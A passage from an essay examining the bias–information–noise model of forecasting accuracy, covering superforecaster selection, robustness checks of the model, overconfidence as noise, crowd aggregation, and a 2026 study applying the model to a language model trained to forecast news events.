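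Bias may be harder to reduce than noise because forecasters have to find a suitable set of past cases and look up how they turned out, whereas they can cut noise by avoiding extreme probabilities. The authors think that teams reduced bias because the project had coached them to question one another. That is plausible, but every team received the coaching, so there were no uncoached teams to compare them with. The authors also warn that they came up with all of these explanations after seeing the results.

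### The problem with selecting the best

The reduction in noise among superforecasters is easier to explain, because the project chose them for their low Brier scores, and noise raises Brier scores. Atanasov and Himmelstein note that the only criterion was a forecaster's rank at the end of a season, which usually had more than 100 questions. Less bias and more information would also have helped people qualify, but if noise causes most of the differences in accuracy, choosing the most accurate people will mostly select people with little noise.

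Noisy forecasters can qualify as superforecasters by luck, so Satopää and colleagues go too far in calling it logically impossible. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated large tournaments and found that the winner is less likely to be one of the few best forecasters than intuition suggests. Some superforecasters may therefore have been noisy forecasters who had a good year. But luck in the qualifying year can't explain the group's low noise afterwards, since their later scores came from new questions.

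Superforecasters also worked in elite teams when they made those later forecasts. Teamwork alone doesn't explain their advantage over regular trained teams, whose noise was more than twice as high (0.65 compared with 0.28). *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". The BIN estimates can't separate these two contributions, because the comparisons include no equally successful forecasters who went on working alone.

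## Does the finding about noise hold up?

The tournament estimates depend on quantities that nobody can measure directly, so a wrong model could make noise look more important than it is. Satopää and colleagues ran several checks, starting with simulated forecasts whose bias, information and noise they had chosen.

A simulation used 1,000 datasets of 100 questions each. One simulated group resembled untrained individuals, and the other group's settings varied. The root-mean-square error, a typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, was always below 0.14 and mostly well below 0.05. For comparison, the estimated difference in noise is 0.21 between untrained and trained individuals, and 0.74 between untrained individuals and superforecasters. The method therefore seems precise enough to detect differences of this size. However, the simulated groups had information of 0.3 at most,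 while the estimate for superforecasters is 0.60.

These forecasts came from the BIN model itself, so they test whether the method finds the right numbers when the model is true. To test the method when the model is false, the researchers simulated readings with more extreme values than a bell curve would produce, and questions with related outcomes. The estimates remained reasonably accurate. The researchers also reran the tournament analysis with priors that favoured moderate values over extreme ones, and the results hardly changed.

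In the real data, the researchers checked more than 1,200 pairs of questions in each experimental condition to see whether people who gave higher forecasts on one question also did so on the other. The average correlation was 0.12, and 97% of the correlations were within the range that simulations had shown to be safe. This check is also relevant to the worry that the model counts lasting differences between people as noise. If some volunteers expected much more change than others on every question, the correlations would be higher. The check is less useful for detecting people who consistently exaggerate, since exaggeration raises some forecasts and lowers others.

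The authors then tested how well the model predicted tournament data they had held back. Removing either the noise term or the bias term made its predictions worse, whereas allowing for differences in what forecasters knew had little effect. The authors had no established alternative to compare the model with, only simpler versions of it, so a different kind of model might do better.

The researchers also ran a pilot experiment in which people predicted how computer programs would play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player chooses whether to cooperate or defect. The programs ranged from competitive to cooperative, and forecasters saw some rounds of play before making their predictions. One group saw about twice as many rounds as a control group, which gave them more information. For another group, the researchers added noise by randomly misreporting three moves, either defections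 as cooperation or the reverse. For the last group, they added bias by misreporting moves in only one direction, showing cooperation as defection. The model's estimates correctly reflected all three changes.

The pilot is valuable because the researchers knew what they had changed. But they changed the evidence people saw, so the pilot doesn't show whether the model can identify errors that come from people's own reasoning. The authors write that the strongest test would be to show that the same methods improve forecasts in both simulated and real worlds, and for similar reasons.

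### What else could the model count as noise?

Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that the noise term may absorb systematic effects that the model leaves out. If the model describes trained forecasters better than untrained ones, training could appear to reduce noise when it has done something else. For example, it might have corrected biases that the model counts as noise because they run in opposite directions on different topics.

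The authors think this kind of mistake is unlikely to explain their results, because noise fell with every treatment and the model performed well in the simulations and the pilot. I find the agreement between treatments only moderately reassuring, because the six comparisons reuse the same five kinds of forecasters and all the treatments might correct the same unmodelled error. It helps somewhat that the model overestimates the Brier scores of untrained individuals and superforecasters by a similar amount, about 0.05, so by that measure it doesn't fit one group much worse than the other.

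Commoncog's writer raised similar concerns in a forum discussion of the blog's article, saying that the model's "bias", "information" and "noise" are statistical constructs that may not match what happens in people's heads, and that the researchers had applied them only to old tournament data. A reader added that the researchers had assumed the model was correct and then used it to infer things they couldn't measure. The writer wanted to see the model predict something that an experiment could confirm, but still put the chance that the result was sound at 75%. The prisoner's dilemma pilot partly meets this demand, though it didn't test training, teamwork or selection.

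In psychology, Sundh, Millroth and colleagues (2025) make a broader version of the same complaint in *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise*. They write that researchers often label whatever variation their models can't explain as noise. They recommend studying the pattern of the noise, because different mental processes produce different patterns. Their own model, for instance, uses the mix of exact and variable answers to distinguish analytic from intuitive thinking. The BIN model partly meets this recommendation, since it treats noise as a response to irrelevant signals, but it still measures noise as leftover variation.

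In the same article, Satopää and colleagues report that studies using an older method, the lens model, typically find that inconsistency limits the quality of human judgment more than cognitive bias does. The lens model compares how people use a set of known cues with how well those cues predict the outcome. Agreement between such different methods gives some support to the tournament finding about noise. However, they point out that the lens model is hard to use for geopolitical forecasts, because researchers would need to know which cues each forecaster relied on.

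### Is overconfidence noise or bias?

Satopää and colleagues justify counting overconfidence as noise partly with a 1994 paper by Ido Erev and colleagues, which showed that random error alone can make people look overconfident. Many forecasts of 90% are that high only because an error pushed them up, so the events happen less than 90% of the time, even if nobody tends to exaggerate.

But the model also counts consistent exaggeration as noise. This matters because someone who exaggerates can improve by moving every forecast towards the base rate, without learning anything new or becoming more consistent.

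The simplified example from earlier, with no bias and a base rate of 0.5, shows how much this could matter. Suppose all the forecasters knew exactly how overconfident they were and corrected for it. Their accuracy would then depend only on their usable information, γ²/(γ + δ), which is 0.076 for untrained individuals and 0.409 for superforecasters. An untrained individual who would have said 90% would now say 60%, and a superforecaster would say 76%. The corrected Brier score is

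1/4 − arcsin(γ²/(γ + δ))/(2π).

The table compares the scores before and after this correction. These are my own calculations from the paper's formulas, not published results.

| | Information (γ) | Noise (δ) | Usable information | Brier score before correction | Brier score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.32 | 1.02 | 0.076 | 0.293 | 0.238 |
| Only information changed | 0.60 | 1.02 | 0.222 | 0.259 | 0.214 |
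| Only noise changed | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.171 | 0.236 | 0.223 |
| Superforecasters | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.409 | 0.193 | 0.183 |

The correction reduces noise's share of the superforecasters' advantage from about 61% to 42%, so information now contributes more than noise. But this ranking depends on the order in which the components change, because noise contributes 28% if it changes first and 57% if it changes second. Before the correction, noise contributed more than information in either order.

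Superforecasters' advantage over untrained individuals also shrinks, from 0.100 to 0.055. About 45% of the original gap therefore exists because untrained individuals lose more accuracy through overconfidence than superforecasters do. Information accounts for another 32% of that gap, and the damage that noise does even after correction accounts for the remaining 23%.

This case is extreme because nobody knows their own errors so precisely. It also leaves out bias and uses a base rate well above the tournament's 19%. Still, it suggests that the importance of noise depends heavily on what we call overconfidence. Less noise still helps after the correction, but it is no longer clearly the main reason for the superforecasters' success.

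The definition also affects how surprising the training result is. In *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) say they were surprised that the model attributed over 50% of the gains from training, teaming and tracking to less noise. They had expected training to reduce biases, including overconfidence. But less overconfidence would appear in the model as less noise, so training may still have reduced overconfidence as they expected.

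Researchers could separate overconfidence from random error by giving the same people the same evidence twice, far enough apart that they forget their first answers. Changes between the two forecasts would indicate random error, and forecasts that were too extreme both times would indicate overconfidence. Researchers can't run this test on the tournament data because people had usually had time to see new evidence before they revised their forecasts.

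### Noise that forecasters share

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use "noise" to mean unwanted differences between judgments of the same case. In the BIN model, noise is variation in forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome, so forecasts can be noisy even when everyone agrees. Suppose everyone in the coin game sees the same unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first toss of the round. They all say 0.5 after heads and 0 after tails, so they agree perfectly, but all the variation in their forecasts from round to round is noise.

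If geopolitical forecasters all believed the same false news story, comparing their answers wouldn't reveal the mistake and averaging their forecasts wouldn't remove it. Satopää and colleagues estimate how similar people's readings of the evidence are, but they can't tell whether the similarity comes from shared information or shared noise.

If teammates had only talked each other into the same mistakes, they would have disagreed less, but each person's forecasts would have been just as noisy in the BIN sense. The lower noise estimated for teams therefore suggests that they did more than copy one another's errors.

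### What happens when forecasts are combined

In a later study of crowd forecasts, Satopää and colleagues used the model to explain why combining forecasts improves accuracy. This is a useful check because averaging can cancel people's errors but can't add new facts. If the model measures noise correctly, most of the benefit from averaging should come from less noise.

For untrained individuals 30 days before resolution, averaging probabilities did reduce noise, which improved the Brier score by 0.07. It also increased bias and reduced information, which worsened the score by about 0.02, so the net improvement was about 0.05. Bias increased because averaging probabilities tends to pull forecasts towards 50%. Averaging on the probit scale instead left bias and information roughly unchanged. Averaging can cancel only errors that differ between people, so the large reduction in noise suggests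 that much of the individuals' noise wasn't shared.

Prediction markets improved accuracy by reducing bias, reducing noise and increasing information. In these markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a forecast. Among methods that didn't require data on past performance, the markets increased information the most and improved accuracy the most. However, this comparison used only the tournament's second year, when the markets had suitable control groups.

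No method clearly beat averaging for superforecasters. Differences between the methods that needed no past data were small and not statistically significant, and averaging did as well as methods trained on past results except when questions were close to resolving. The authors conclude that most of the remaining disagreement among superforecasters was noise. Mellers and colleagues give a related explanation for why the project didn't need to make superforecasters' combined forecasts more extreme. They say superforecasters had already shared their information widely. People working alone each held different pieces of evidence, so their average forecast understated what they collectively knew.

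The study also shows that "information" in the BIN model can depend on confidence as well as knowledge. One method used past results to shift the average forecast up or down and make it more or less extreme. By the model's estimates, this adjustment reduced bias and increased information, even though it involved no new research into the events. The authors reasonably describe this as making better use of what the crowd already knew, but it means that a higher information score doesn't prove anyone has found more evidence.

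These results make the noise term more credible, but they aren't an independent replication, because the study used the same model and tournament as the original paper. If the tournament's questions or volunteers were unusual in some way that favours noise reduction, both studies would share the problem.

### A different result for language models

Turtel and colleagues applied the BIN model to new data in August 2026. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, a language model whose weights OpenAI has made public, to forecast news events. Each question came with articles published before a cutoff date. During training, the language model produced eight forecasts per question, and the researchers adjusted it to make the better-scoring forecasts more likely.

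The researchers repeated the training with five scoring rules. All five reward honest probabilities on average, but they weight mistakes differently. The logarithmic rule, for example, penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier rule. They then tested each version on 965 questions not used in training, collecting five forecasts per question. The table shows how much bias, information and noise contributed to the improvement, as percentages of the original model's estimated Brier score. Negative numbers mean that a component made accuracy worse.

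| Scoring rule used in training | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 6.06% | 1.29% | 2.60% |
| Brier | 5.75% | 3.70% | 0.44% |
| Spherical | 6.35% | 2.16% | −0.38% |
| Beta(2,8), which emphasizes low probabilities | 6.63% | 1.90% | 0.36% |
| Beta(8,8), which emphasizes probabilities near 50% | 3.73% | 3.68% | −1.57% |

Noise reduction was never the largest part of the gain. When the researchers scored each of the five forecasts, bias reduction was the largest part under every rule, although information almost matched it under Beta(8,8). When they used the median of the five forecasts instead, information was the largest part under Beta(8,8), at 3.50% compared with 1.89% for bias.

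This result makes it less likely that the BIN model automatically attributes improvements to noise reduction. It also suggests that noise reduction isn't the main route to better forecasting in every setting. Feedback is one likely reason for the difference. The language model trained on 7,076 questions with known answers, so it could learn how often to expect a yes. In training, 27% of the answers were yes, close to the 28.5% in the test. The trained versions did give low probabilities much more often than the original model. The tournament's tutorial included advice to look for base rates but couldn't provide thousands of graded examples.

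The study covers only one language model and one set of questions, and the main comparison uses a single training run for each rule. The researchers ran the logarithmic and Brier versions three times each and found that small differences in accuracy changed from run to run. The way each version improved was more stable, with the Brier versions again having more information and the logarithmic versions less bias and noise. Two of the five authors, Satopää and Tetlock, helped create the BIN model, so this isn't an independent test of it.
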